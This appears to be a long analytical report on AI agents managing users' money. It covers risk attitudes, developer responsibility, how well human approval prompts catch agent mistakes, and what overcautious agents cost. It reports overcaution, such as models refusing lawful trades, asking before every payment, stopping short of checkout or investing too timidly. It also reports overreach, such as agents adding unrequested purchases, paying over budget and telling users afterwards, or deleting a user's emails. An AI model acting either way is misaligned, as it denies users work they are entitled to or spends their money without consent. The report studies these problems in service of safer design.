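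The case for the proxy is strongest if people care about the risks themselves as well as the results. Suppose a financial adviser secretly bets a cautious client's retirement savings on a long shot and wins, leaving her with slightly more money than a safe investment would have. If she cares only about money, she has lost nothing, but many people would feel wronged. A proxy that copied her attitude to risk would never have placed the bet. A proxy also avoids paternalism, and users may trust an agent more if it takes the risks they would take. This matters most when the agent speaks for its owner, such as when it negotiates a price.

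The tool model fits better if an attitude to risk is only a means to an end. Someone who always chooses the safest option may end up with much less at retirement than she wanted, even though she was cautious in order to retire comfortably. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare tools to the investment menus in US workplace pension plans, and reproduce an illustration from Charles Schwab for the years 1970 to 2014. Its conservative portfolio turned $10,000 into about $390,000, with a maximum loss of 14%, while the aggressive one reached about $892,000, with a maximum loss of 44%. A customer can understand that choice without knowing any decision theory, though past returns don't guarantee future ones.

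Fixed tools are also easier to evaluate. A developer can test a cautious, a moderate and a bold agent and publish the results of each, which is harder to do for a million proxies that each copy a different person.

Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards tools, but they describe several arrangements in between. A developer could let an agent copy its user's attitude to risk unless that attitude is unreasonable, or give every agent a default that users can adjust slightly. The developer could also make the agent more cautious as the sums grow. Robinhood already combines the two models by letting customers choose their agents' strategy but not letting the agents sell shares short.

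### What developers owe their users

Developers remain responsible even when they let users choose how much risk an agent takes, because developers decide which options users have. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers have a duty of care, meaning they must take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. A developer is negligent if it misses a risk it should have known about, and reckless if it knows about a risk and does too little about it. To avoid negligence, developers should test agents extensively before release, including how they behave with different attitudes to risk. They should then publish the agents' track records, limit the agents' reckless behaviour, and tell users which losses they will take responsibility for.

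If the developer relies on the user to approve actions, it also has to give her a realistic chance to object. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 after warning its test driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. A payment agent could also leave its user too little time to react by asking her to approve 12 transfers just before a deadline. She would have approved them, but her q would be close to zero, partly because of the developer's design.

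The developer also needs a default for users it knows nothing about. The philosopher Lara Buchak holds that someone who decides for a stranger should assume the most cautious attitude to risk that is still reasonable. In one of her examples, a driver finds that the back seat belts in a shared car are broken. He would need the passengers' permission to drive them without working belts, but not to fix the belts and arrive late.

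Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this counts losses but ignores missed gains. A client whose planner is too cautious can fairly complain that she lost a chance at money she wanted. They are right, but a cautious default is easier to correct if the agent tells the user about it early. A user who finds her agent too timid after a month has missed a month of gains and can change the setting, whereas an agent that was too bold may already have lost her rent money. This supports a cautious start but doesn't justify keeping the agent cautious for 45 years.

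### How can an agent learn its owner's attitude?

The simplest way to measure people's attitude to risk is to ask them, and it works surprisingly well. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, people rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Their answers measured their overall attitude fairly reliably, as did facts about their lives, such as whether they smoked and how many traffic offences they had. These measures also predicted how people behaved in experiments with real money.

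Clatterbuck and colleagues also trust observed behaviour, since a record of someone's trades shows what she did with her own money. But the record doesn't show why she did it or which alternatives she considered. Her memory of past decisions is less reliable than the record, because people forget details and like to present themselves well.

They advise against economists' most common method, asking people to choose between hypothetical lotteries. In one standard version, the safer lottery pays $2.00 or $1.60 and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rises from 10% to 100% in ten steps, and the researcher notes when the person switches to the riskier lottery. Someone who cares only about the average payoff switches at the fifth step. But people become more cautious when the prizes are real, particularly when they are large, and different tests rank the same people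 in different orders. An agent trained on such choices could learn the quirks of the test instead of its owner's attitude to risk.

How much risk a person will take also depends on the setting. Someone may risk missing flights and still be very cautious with her pension. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* found that people's choices changed depending on whether their gains compounded or came in fixed amounts. An agent that learned from an owner's $10 bets might therefore misjudge how much risk she wants to take with her savings.

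Clatterbuck and colleagues propose starting with the 0 to 10 question and sorting users into five broad groups, each with a matching agent. For a flight abroad, the most cautious agent would get its user to the airport six hours early, while the boldest would allow only one hour. Each agent could then learn from feedback, but would apply it only to the area it came from, so that a user's habits at airports wouldn't affect her investments. Instructions might be enough to create these agents, since *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that models change their risk scores when given different investor profiles, though each model has its own default.

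This is a sensible way to measure risk tolerance. To judge risk capacity, the agent would also have to ask when its owner needs the money and what other savings she has.

### A gambler and a retiree

Carl has $20,000 in savings and wants his agent to put all of it into options that expire the same day. He rates his willingness to take risks at 10, and his trading history is consistent with that rating. His attitude to risk is clear by the methods Clatterbuck and colleagues trust most, so an agent acting purely as his proxy would make the trades.

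But a person's actions don't always show what he wants. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish the preferences people state and the ones their actions reveal from their "deep" preferences, which reflect their lasting values. If Carl has twice tried to stop gambling, an agent that copies his behaviour will help him keep gambling. The researchers set deep preferences aside as too hard to measure, and say that developers should deal with such conflicts by imposing limits.

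A tool with limits does better here. It could let Carl risk $1,000 but not the other $19,000. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that a human adviser can't stop a client from putting all his savings into crypto, but doesn't have to help him do it. The developer shouldn't set the same limit for everyone, though, since a customer with $10 million can afford to lose $20,000. A developer that earns money from every trade also has a reason to set the limit too high, so it shouldn't be the only one to decide. Carl could also get around the limit by installing OpenClaw, so the limit would mostly protect people who want help stopping or haven't thought about the risk.

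Margaret, a 72-year-old retiree with $200,000 in savings, tells her agent that she withdraws $1,000 a month. She actually withdraws $1,500, because she forgot to count car repairs, gifts and dental bills. The agent keeps $60,000 in cash to cover five years of withdrawals and invests the other $140,000 in shares. At her real rate of spending, the cash lasts only 40 months. If shares fall by 44% in that time, her $140,000 becomes about $78,000, and she may have to sell before prices recover. She also can't easily earn the money back. Young people can take more risk partly because they have decades of earnings ahead of them, as The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?* explains.

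Neither model solves this by itself, because a proxy that copied Margaret's attitude perfectly and a tool that offered her a sensible menu would both rely on the same wrong number. Read-only access to her bank account would help more. The agent could compare her estimate with a year of statements, show her the difference and ask which figure to use. The rule for interruptions justifies the question, since it takes her a few minutes and a mistake could cost tens of thousands of dollars. She is also likely to catch the mistake when she sees her own spending.

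If Margaret insists on $1,000 a month, the agent should still plan for $1,500 until she can explain what she will cut. That means keeping another $30,000 in cash. If shares earn five percentage points more than cash, this costs her about $1,500 a year, or one month's spending.

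## How users loosen control, and whether approval catches mistakes

Asking an owner to approve each payment helps only if she leaves the requests turned on and catches the mistakes in them. Most of the evidence on both points comes from programmers. They were among the first people to work with agents all day, and they see far more approval prompts than someone paying household bills.

### From approving steps to watching results

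Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

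People can trust an agent more and also interrupt it more, because they supervise it differently once they stop approving each step. A user who approves every step can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she turns the prompts off, interrupting is her main way to stop the agent, so she watches what it does and steps in when something looks wrong. Anthropic thinks many users have moved from approving each step to watching and interrupting.

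Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, and may have been more trusting from the start. Many interruptions also had little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

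Watching also works better for code than for money. A programmer can test the agent's work before releasing it, and can usually restore the old version. An agent can send a wire transfer in less time than the median turn of 45 seconds, and Summer Yue lost 200 emails while she was watching. An owner can safely switch from approving payments to watching them only if she can cancel or reverse them.

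Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls, or requests to use a tool, from agents its customers had built. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73%.

The 0.8% is a share of steps, not tasks, so the share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be higher. An agent that looks something up 124 times and then sends one wire transfer takes an irreversible action in only 0.8% of its steps. Finance also made up no more than a few percent of the tool calls in the sample, while software engineering made up nearly half. One group of agents traded cryptocurrency for profit with little human direction, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

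### How many dangerous requests do people stop?

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped making approval of each action the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment Anthropic ran before the change. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

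These results probably make human review look worse than it is. Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product. The testers weren't protecting their own projects and knew they were being evaluated, so they could reasonably assume that a wrong click would do no harm. The fall from 17% to 5% also compares different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. Those who had already got through 50 prompts may have been hastier to begin with.

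People do much better when they are looking for danger. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players decided which of an agent's commands to approve. Across 40,000 plays, they caught about two thirds of the threats. This wasn't a controlled study, and the game's developer agrees that some of the commands were ambiguous. An owner approving a bill isn't looking for an attack, so she would probably catch fewer.

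Anthropic found that in ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts for single actions. Most of those actions are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve them too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. This suggests that they read plans, but it isn't a rate of caught mistakes, because many of them probably want a different approach and haven't spotted a danger. Users have opinions about what they will get, which a plan describes, while a single command is often a technical detail.

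### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to each approval request as the requests pile up. Some people respond by turning the requests off. Anthropic reported that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed approval requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands on their computer, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests bypassed.

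*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents involving agents and people's files. Weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. Since the paper covers only incidents, it doesn't show how often people turn off prompts without trouble.

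Fatigue also makes a record of approvals hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that someone who keeps approving requests may be tired or facing a deadline rather than more trusting of the agent. A payment app that raised an agent's spending limit after 20 approvals in a row could therefore give the most freedom to agents whose owners check requests least carefully.

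But fatigue can't be the whole problem, because Anthropic's testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. If the same were true of payments, asking users for approval less often would help only a little.

### Do people check payments more carefully?

People probably catch more mistakes when approving payments than when approving a coding agent's actions. A household agent might ask about ten payments a month, while a coding agent can ask dozens of questions in a day. Most people also understand "$900 to a roofer" more easily than a line of code, and they care more about their own money than about a vendor's test project. But they could still miss a $140 payment to a company with nearly the right name, because it looks like any other bill.

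In the most relevant experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 US adults who don't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including adding $12 of travel insurance and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

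One group had to approve or deny every action. About 35% approved the insurance and 32% the lounge pass, so roughly two thirds stopped each purchase. That is far better than 13.6%, though the participants weren't spending real money. Some may also have thought the insurance was a good idea, in which case approving it wasn't a mistake.

Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending. This reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group stopped only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided everything. The rules were seldom the direct cause of the missed actions. For spending, 31 of the 35 people chose "ask", and 61% of them approved each of the two purchases when the agent asked.

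Yan can't explain why participants approved so much. They may have felt that choosing "ask" had already protected them. Participants in every group reported feeling in control, so that feeling is a poor measure of how well an owner is checking.

The contents of the approval prompt also matter. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests involving email, documents and purchasing. In one example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv". The recipient is correct and the filename looks normal, but the file contains the individual invoices the user wanted to keep private. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

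| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the overall consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

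Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last gain, from replacing a log with a statement of the consequence, may have been luck, because the study was too small to rule out no effect. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, which would make people suspicious. In real life nearly all of an agent's requests are legitimate, so people would probably stop fewer of the unsafe ones.

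Under the rule for when an agent should ask, asking becomes worthwhile at about $220 if people catch 45% of mistakes, as with the short descriptions, and at about $150 if they catch 65%, as with the travel insurance. The threshold was $735 with Anthropic's catch rate of 13.6%. The 45% and 65% rates come from simulations, and nobody has published a catch rate for real payments by agents.

### What happens when people approve payments to fraudsters

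There is more real-money evidence on payments people make themselves. UK customers authorised £576.4 million of transfers to fraudsters in 2025, in 248,070 cases, according to Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.3bn in 2025*. In Ireland, payments that criminals tricked customers into authorising now make up 45% of payment fraud by value, up from 35% in 2024, according to The Irish Times' *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026).

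Many of these people probably checked the amount and the recipient and approved the payment they meant to make, but they were wrong about who the recipient was. Approval can catch a payment that an agent has invented, but it is a much weaker defence when a fake shop has fooled both the agent and its owner.

Targeted warnings help some people. National Australia Bank alerts customers when a payment to a new recipient looks suspicious. Customers abandoned more than A$195 million of payments in six months after these alerts, according to BioCatch's *Scam prevention*. BioCatch sells fraud-detection software, and some of the abandoned payments were probably legitimate. The bank's fraud executive acknowledged in iTnews' *NAB prompts lead customers to reconsider $50m in payments* that many customers go ahead after an alert.

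People who override payment warnings often have reason to. Santander UK asked customers who were buying something on Facebook Marketplace whether they had seen the item in person. BioCatch's *Future of friction in payments* reports that the bank initially stopped 7,950 customers who then changed their answer and paid. Only 240, about 3%, later reported a scam. A customer who overrides a warning and receives what she paid for learns that warnings can be wrong, and she may override the next one faster.

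The UK's payments regulator concluded that warnings could work better if banks aimed them at riskier payments and considered when to show them (Payment Systems Regulator's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud*). By the time buyers reach the payment screen, they have usually chosen an item and want it. An agent can check with its owner earlier, while the owner is still comparing sellers and has less reason to defend a choice.

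### What people say they would delegate

Survey results vary widely on how much people trust AI agents with money. In a survey of 4,050 people covered by Biometric Update's *Banks prepare for AI agents, but consumers hesitate to hand over control*, only 6% of Europeans would let AI open a savings account from start to finish. But ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* (2026) reported that 69% of Americans would let AI buy something without their approval.

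Much of the difference between the surveys comes from what they ask. Someone who would let an agent reorder washing powder but not open a bank account could count as willing in one survey and unwilling in the other. Answers also depend on the limits set on the agent. In an Accenture survey of more than 25,000 people in 16 countries, 32% said they would let an agent make the final choice within a budget and other preferences, but only 9% would let it complete purchases without their approval (TechRadar's *Are we finally starting to trust agents?*).

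People are also wary of an agent acting in their name even when they approve the action first. In PYMNTS Intelligence's *Giving AI Credit*, 63% of 2,304 US consumers would let an agent compare credit offers, but only 49% would let it submit an application they had approved.

People sometimes give agents more control than they say they would, and sometimes less. PaymentsJournal's *Consumers are putting more financial decisions in AI's hands* cites a Plaid finding that 44% of consumers would trust an agent to trade on its own, yet only about 0.7% of Robinhood's customers have opened an agent account. Saying yes to a survey is clearly much easier than depositing money, though the product is also new and Robinhood's customers aren't typical consumers.

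Some people are more cautious in surveys than in practice. PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Money Prompt* found that interest in letting AI manage money directly fell from 20% in late 2025 to 16% in the summer of 2026, while more people connected their bank and card accounts to AI assistants. These trends are consistent if the connections are read-only, since people may only want advice. But changing one setting can turn a connected assistant into an agent that makes payments.

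In HomePage News' *Survey foretells future of brands marketing to AI agents*, 38% of consumers said they had bought something inside ChatGPT, although 29% wanted final approval of purchases. Buying something inside ChatGPT doesn't necessarily mean delegating the payment, since a shopper can choose a lamp there and press the buy button herself.

Yan's experiment shows the gap most clearly. Nearly everyone wanted the agent to ask about spending, but most then approved things they hadn't requested. Surveys are therefore a reasonable guide to the settings a new user should start with, but a worse guide to how closely she will supervise the agent six months later. Some people seem to know that they may supervise poorly. In The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents*, 43% of 2,026 US adults said they weren't confident they could judge whether an agent's request was legitimate.

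### Asking less often, about more important things

Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Bank of America wants a human to authorise any money that leaves an account. Anthropic is probably right about a $12 payment to a familiar shop, which the account owner is likely to approve without checking and can dispute later. But its evidence comes mostly from software, where people can undo mistakes. Approval is often the last chance to stop a $20,000 wire. If 1% of such wires are wrong, even a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of mistakes prevents an average of $27 in losses per wire.

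An agent can ask less often if its owner approves a plan with a budget. Say Ruth's agent is booking a weekend in Lisbon. If it asks her about the flight, hotel, train, museum and insurance one at a time, each request might look fine even if the dates are wrong or the total is $400 more than she wanted to spend. If it shows her the whole trip first, with the dates and a total of $900, she can check both and approve once. The agent can then book without asking again unless the dates change or the cost goes over $900. A card with a $900 limit should enforce the budget.

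Rules for routine payments can be narrower than "ask me about spending". Yan suggests that a system could notice when a user keeps approving payments to the same recipient and offer to allow them in future, while still asking about new recipients. If 36 of Ruth's 40 monthly payments go to companies she already pays, in the usual amounts, she would see four requests instead of 40. But the rule has to settle whether a payment is allowed, a decision that the people in Yan's study who chose "ask" had only postponed.

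For payments that are easy to reverse, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel. An agent about to move $500 into Ruth's savings could tell her and then wait ten minutes. Ruth doesn't need to respond, but the countdown doesn't protect her if the message arrives at two in the morning, so it should run only when she is likely to see the message.

The few requests that remain can then include more detail. A useful one would tell Ruth who is being paid, whether she has paid them before, how much of the budget is left, and what she originally asked for. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends telling users whether they can undo the action, so that a crypto transfer doesn't look the same as a card payment. The extra detail takes longer to read. Hossain and colleagues measured 33 seconds for their most informative prompt. At that rate, four requests a month would take Ruth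 a little over two minutes, while 40 would take 22 minutes and she would probably start skimming.

Even a better approval prompt can't show Ruth that a convincing seller is a fraud. For a large, unexpected transfer, Which? recommends checking the request through a trusted phone number or website. It's safer for Ruth to find the number herself, because if a fraudster has fooled her agent, the agent may give her the fraudster's number.

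## What overcautious agents cost

Read-only connections, spending caps and approval prompts prevent losses by limiting what an agent does. An agent is overcautious when it refuses, asks or stops even though acting would have served its user better. This failure rarely makes the news because an unpaid bill or savings left in cash give reporters little to write about.

### Four forms of overcaution

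Ruth's agent could be overcautious in four ways:

- It could refuse a lawful request, such as buying $200 of a risky share with money she can spare.
- It could ask too often, for example before every payment to her usual electricity supplier.
- It could stop before the end, filling a shopping basket and leaving her to check out.
- It could invest too timidly for her goals, keeping her retirement savings in cash for 20 years.

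Timid investing is the hardest form of overcaution to notice, because the agent seems to be working and the balance never falls. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that an agent far more cautious than its user fails to represent her, just as a reckless one does.

An agent is sometimes right to refuse. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks, distinguishes refusing a safe, legitimate action without a valid reason from refusing because of a policy or a missing approval. Whether a refusal is justified is harder to judge for investments. If Owen asks his agent to put his rent money into options, the request is lawful, but the agent is right to object because he can't afford the loss. The objection is still reasonable if the options then triple in value, since the agent couldn't have known they would.

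### Models that resist trading

In July 2026 an analyst asked Vlad Tenev how investments had performed for Robinhood customers who used outside agents. Tenev gave no returns, according to Robinhood's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), but said that connecting an AI product such as Claude Code or Codex took quite a bit of technical skill. He added that the models weren't familiar with trading, so "sometimes they'll fight you", and customers had to work hard to get them to do what they wanted.

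Tenev didn't say how often this happened or with which models. Robinhood earns more when agents trade more, so it has a reason to treat reluctance as a fault. A good human adviser might also have questioned some of these trades.

But if customers can get past a refusal by persisting, it stops the wrong people. A determined gambler will reword the request until the order goes through, while a careful investor who wanted an ordinary share fund may give up. It would be better for the agent to state its objection once, then place the trade if the customer confirms it and the account's limits allow it. The in-app agents Robinhood announced in September make it easier to connect an agent, but they don't necessarily use models that are less likely to refuse trades.

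### Obstacles outside the agent

An agent can also fail to finish a task because a shop or bank won't let it. When Meta launched Muse in September 2026, PYMNTS tested it on three basic errands. It struggled with all three, though PYMNTS didn't blame the AI's reasoning. The tester had to share credentials through a secure link and connect apps one by one, and a checkout still didn't go through.

When a checkout rejects an agent, the user has to finish the errand herself, so to her it looks like the agent was overcautious. But giving the agent more freedom won't fix this, because the checkout will still reject it.

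| What the user sees | Likely cause | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent declines to place a lawful trade | The model's training or instructions | Clearer instructions, or another model |
| The agent asks before every small purchase | Its approval settings | A rule for familiar shops and small sums |
| The agent fills the basket but can't pay | The shop's defences against bots | A checkout that accepts agents |
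| The agent reads the balance but can't pay a bill | The bank's policy | An official connection for payments |

An owner who misreads why her agent is failing may make things worse. For example, if the agent keeps failing at checkout and she turns off approval prompts that weren't the cause, she removes a safeguard without fixing the checkout.

### How much risk do language models take?

An agent's caution with investments may come from the model itself. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) gave 50 models five tests of risk-taking, repeating each 100 times. In one test, the model has $10 and can bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning 2.5 times the stake. Each dollar bet gains about 15 cents on average, so betting all $10 gives the highest average return. Some models bet the full amount, and others bet nothing.

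A model that took more risk than others with small sums generally also did so when the researchers multiplied the stakes by 10 or 100. But even models from the same family could differ a lot, so updating an agent's model might change how the agent invests without its owner noticing.

The researchers then trained five of the models on up to 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. This is a small version of alignment training, which developers use to make models behave as people intend. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. In some cases, the trained models refused to invest at all. The trained models remained more cautious even when the researchers told them to be bolder.

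Putting 8% less money into shares would cost most investors little. Suppose Ruth's agent would normally put 60% of her $80,000 in shares, but cuts that amount by 8%, to about $44,000. The researchers told the models that shares had returned an average of 9.08% a year and government bonds 4.25%. At those rates, moving the money from shares to bonds would cost Ruth about $185 a year on average. If her agent refused to buy any shares and bought bonds instead, she would lose about $2,300 a year. So alignment training is mainly a concern if it makes an agent avoid shares altogether, rather than just making it slightly more cautious.

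The experiment is also only a rough guide to current agents. Ouyang and colleagues used models available in January 2025, many of them small, and 178 examples are a crude substitute for large developers' training.

Other studies disagree about whether models are too cautious. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini took less risk than human participants. But *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (Hartley, Hamill and colleagues) found that most of the models tested were risk-neutral, meaning they chose the option with the best average result, however risky it was. Most people prefer some safety, so a risk-neutral agent would take more risk than they want.

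### Can an owner make a timid model bolder?

Simple instructions change how most models behave. In *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave ten models, including GPT-5, the standard series of ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. They ran the series 35 times for each of several prompts. One prompt told the model to be "highly cautious and risk-avoiding", and another told it to be an adventure-seeker who loves risk. They compared each model's average choices under these two prompts to measure how easily a prompt changed its behaviour.

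Eight of the ten models responded strongly to instructions to be cautious or bold. The exceptions were DeepSeek-chat, which took more risk when told to be cautious, and a small Llama model, which hardly reacted. The Llama model gave 138 unusable answers over 450 requests, so it may have been bad at the task. These results are consistent with the finding that extra caution survives prompting, because an aligned model told to be bold can become bolder and still be more cautious than an unaligned model given the same instruction.

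Mazyaki and colleagues also found that Gemini-2.0-flash-lite and DeepSeek Reasoner chose safer lotteries when told they were a woman than when told they were a man. GPT models showed no such difference. The prompts described the model, not its user, but an agent that takes on its owner's traits could take too little risk for women who never asked for caution.

Instructions about risk can also affect decisions that shouldn't depend on risk tolerance. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested models in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best bid is whatever the item is worth to the bidder, however cautious she is. If a used bicycle is worth $100 to Ruth, bidding $95 won't reduce the price she pays if she wins, but it could lose her a bicycle she could have bought for $97. Yet telling the models to be risk-averse increased their average underbid from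 2.67 to 4.71. Telling Claude 3.5 Haiku to be risk-seeking made it overbid by 8.40. An owner who wants careful investments is therefore better off specifying what share of her savings to keep in cash than telling her agent to "be careful".

Newer studies also find that models differ in how they handle risk. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports attitudes that are stable but vary between models. In the poker games of *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), most models took fewer risks as each hand became more expensive to enter, but some cut back much more than others, and Claude changed its play the most.

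People also differ from one another more than copies of the same model do. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) had 100 agents running Llama-3.3-70B play a foraging game in which bolder choices exposed them to predators. The agents' average risk preference score was slightly lower than that of human players (0.65 compared with 0.74), but their scores varied much less (a spread of 0.19 compared with 0.33). Even if a model's default matched the average person's risk preference, it would be too timid for some owners and too bold for others.

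### Completing errands without breaking trust

An agent can look safe if researchers test it only on things it shouldn't do, since an agent that does nothing would get a perfect score. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that one category of tests mostly measures safety alone. *AgentBoundary* (2026) argues that researchers need to measure useful work, unsafe behaviour and unnecessary refusals separately.

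Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, tested agents in a simulated world of shops, clinics, landlords and friends. The agents attempted 104 errands and 60 traps, three times each. In one trap, the user says "see what Dana thinks" about a draft the user hasn't approved, and the agent should ask before sending it. Each trap has a matching control in which acting is right, such as a version where the user agrees to send the draft. An overcautious agent would do well on the traps and badly on the controls.

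The researchers work for Wajo, which makes the best-performing agent, Fo. They tested Fo with and without guardrails, checks that can hold or edit a message before it goes out.

| Agent | Errands completed | Traps without a violation | Controls passed | User replies per control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 42% | 74% | 92% | Not recorded |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 50% | 59% | 95% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 72% | 94% | 0.06 |
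| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 75% | 94% | 0.16 |
| Fo without guardrails | 70% | 88% | 93% | 0.40 |
| Fo | 71% | 94% | 91% | 0.42 |

Fo completed the most errands and committed the fewest violations, so an agent can be made safer without becoming less useful. Because Fo had the same tools as the three models with only basic instructions, much of its lead over them came from its more detailed instructions and its checks. When shipping pushed an order over budget, Fo stopped at the checkout, while those three models paid and told the user afterwards.

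Still, Fo's caution had drawbacks. The user had to reply about 42 times per 100 controls, compared with 6 to 19 times for the basic models. Fo also failed more controls. In most of the messages it edited, Fo's privacy guardrail removed something the user had asked to share, such as her travel dates.

Whether the guardrails are worthwhile depends on how common traps are. Suppose 1 errand in 20 contains one. Over 2,000 errands, the guardrails would prevent about 6 violations but cause about 39 more failures to act when the agent should, or almost 7 for each violation prevented. That is worthwhile if the violation would have sent a relative's diagnosis to a group of friends, but probably not if it would have cost $5. The calculation may overstate the failures, because the controls closely resemble traps and most real errands don't. The difference on the controls (38 failures compared with 29)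 could also be partly due to chance.

All the agents passed at least 91% of the controls, but none completed more than 71% of the errands. Failing to finish was therefore a bigger problem than holding back after the user had agreed. Some of these failures were overcaution, because the agent gave up at the first setback. Others came from poor searching or missing tools. OpenClaw, for example, had no way to keep a list of open tasks.

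The results come from invented businesses and a simulated user that made the wrong decision 11% of the time. Wajo had an obvious interest in the comparison, though it reported where its own agent did worse.

Olieslagers and colleagues tested only one version of each model, so their figures don't show whether newer models are improving on both measures. More capable models won't necessarily improve on both. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tested coding agents stronger than those used to build the test and found that they could complete many tasks correctly while causing harm.

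### Why developers lean towards caution or boldness

If an agent gives away $250,000, its developer can expect news coverage. If it leaves its owner's savings in an account that pays almost no interest, the owner may never notice the loss or blame the agent. This gives developers a reason to make agents too cautious. People also tend to be more cautious when they are responsible for others. DeAngelo, McCannon and Wyatt (2026), in *The Role of Responsibility in AI's Strategic Risk-Taking*, describe a 2009 experiment in which people took less risk on someone else's behalf than on their own.

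Competition discourages overcaution, because customers can switch to an agent that finishes the errand. Companies behind the same product can also have different incentives. Unlike Robinhood, the company that built the model may earn nothing from a trade and still get some of the blame for a disaster. This may be partly why Tenev wants bolder models than AI companies supply.

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of agents at IBM. Twelve described a trade-off between reducing risk and preserving the agent's performance. One said of an agent's tools that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Fifteen had restricted their agents to preset actions, responses or formats, and one of them had replaced a flexible agent with a fixed workflow. Seven had users confirm, approve or revise what the agent did.

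The same developers also had reasons to add too few safeguards. Twenty-two said safeguards increased engineering costs, ten said they competed with business priorities, and nine mentioned time pressure. They gave the most attention to risks that threatened the product's success. Overcaution can threaten that success by driving users away, but it doesn't when users never find out what they missed.

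These developers all worked for one large company, and Lee and colleagues chose people who had already dealt with risks in their products. Developers at a start-up competing for its first customers might well be bolder. One IBM developer avoided part of the trade-off by letting users undo whatever the agent did, though some payments can't be undone.

### Who loses most from caution?

An overcautious agent can cost its owner money as well as cause inconvenience. People who favour strict limits may say that caution is only inconvenient, whereas boldness can cost someone their savings. This is mostly right for Ruth's shopping, because if her agent stops at the checkout, she can finish the purchase in a few minutes. But if Owen's agent stops at the landlord's login page on the day the rent is due and doesn't tell him, he may owe a late fee. An agent that stops should tell its owner at once, so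 that the owner still has time to act.

The loss is also larger for people who find the task difficult. Suppose Nadia has limited use of her hands, and an online payment that takes Ruth 5 minutes takes her 40. An agent that makes ten payments a month saves Ruth 50 minutes and Nadia 6 hours and 40 minutes. If it hands half of them back unfinished, Nadia loses more than three hours of that saving. Good evidence on how much disabled people gain from delegating payments is scarce, but a limit chosen for Ruth could remove most of the benefit for Nadia.

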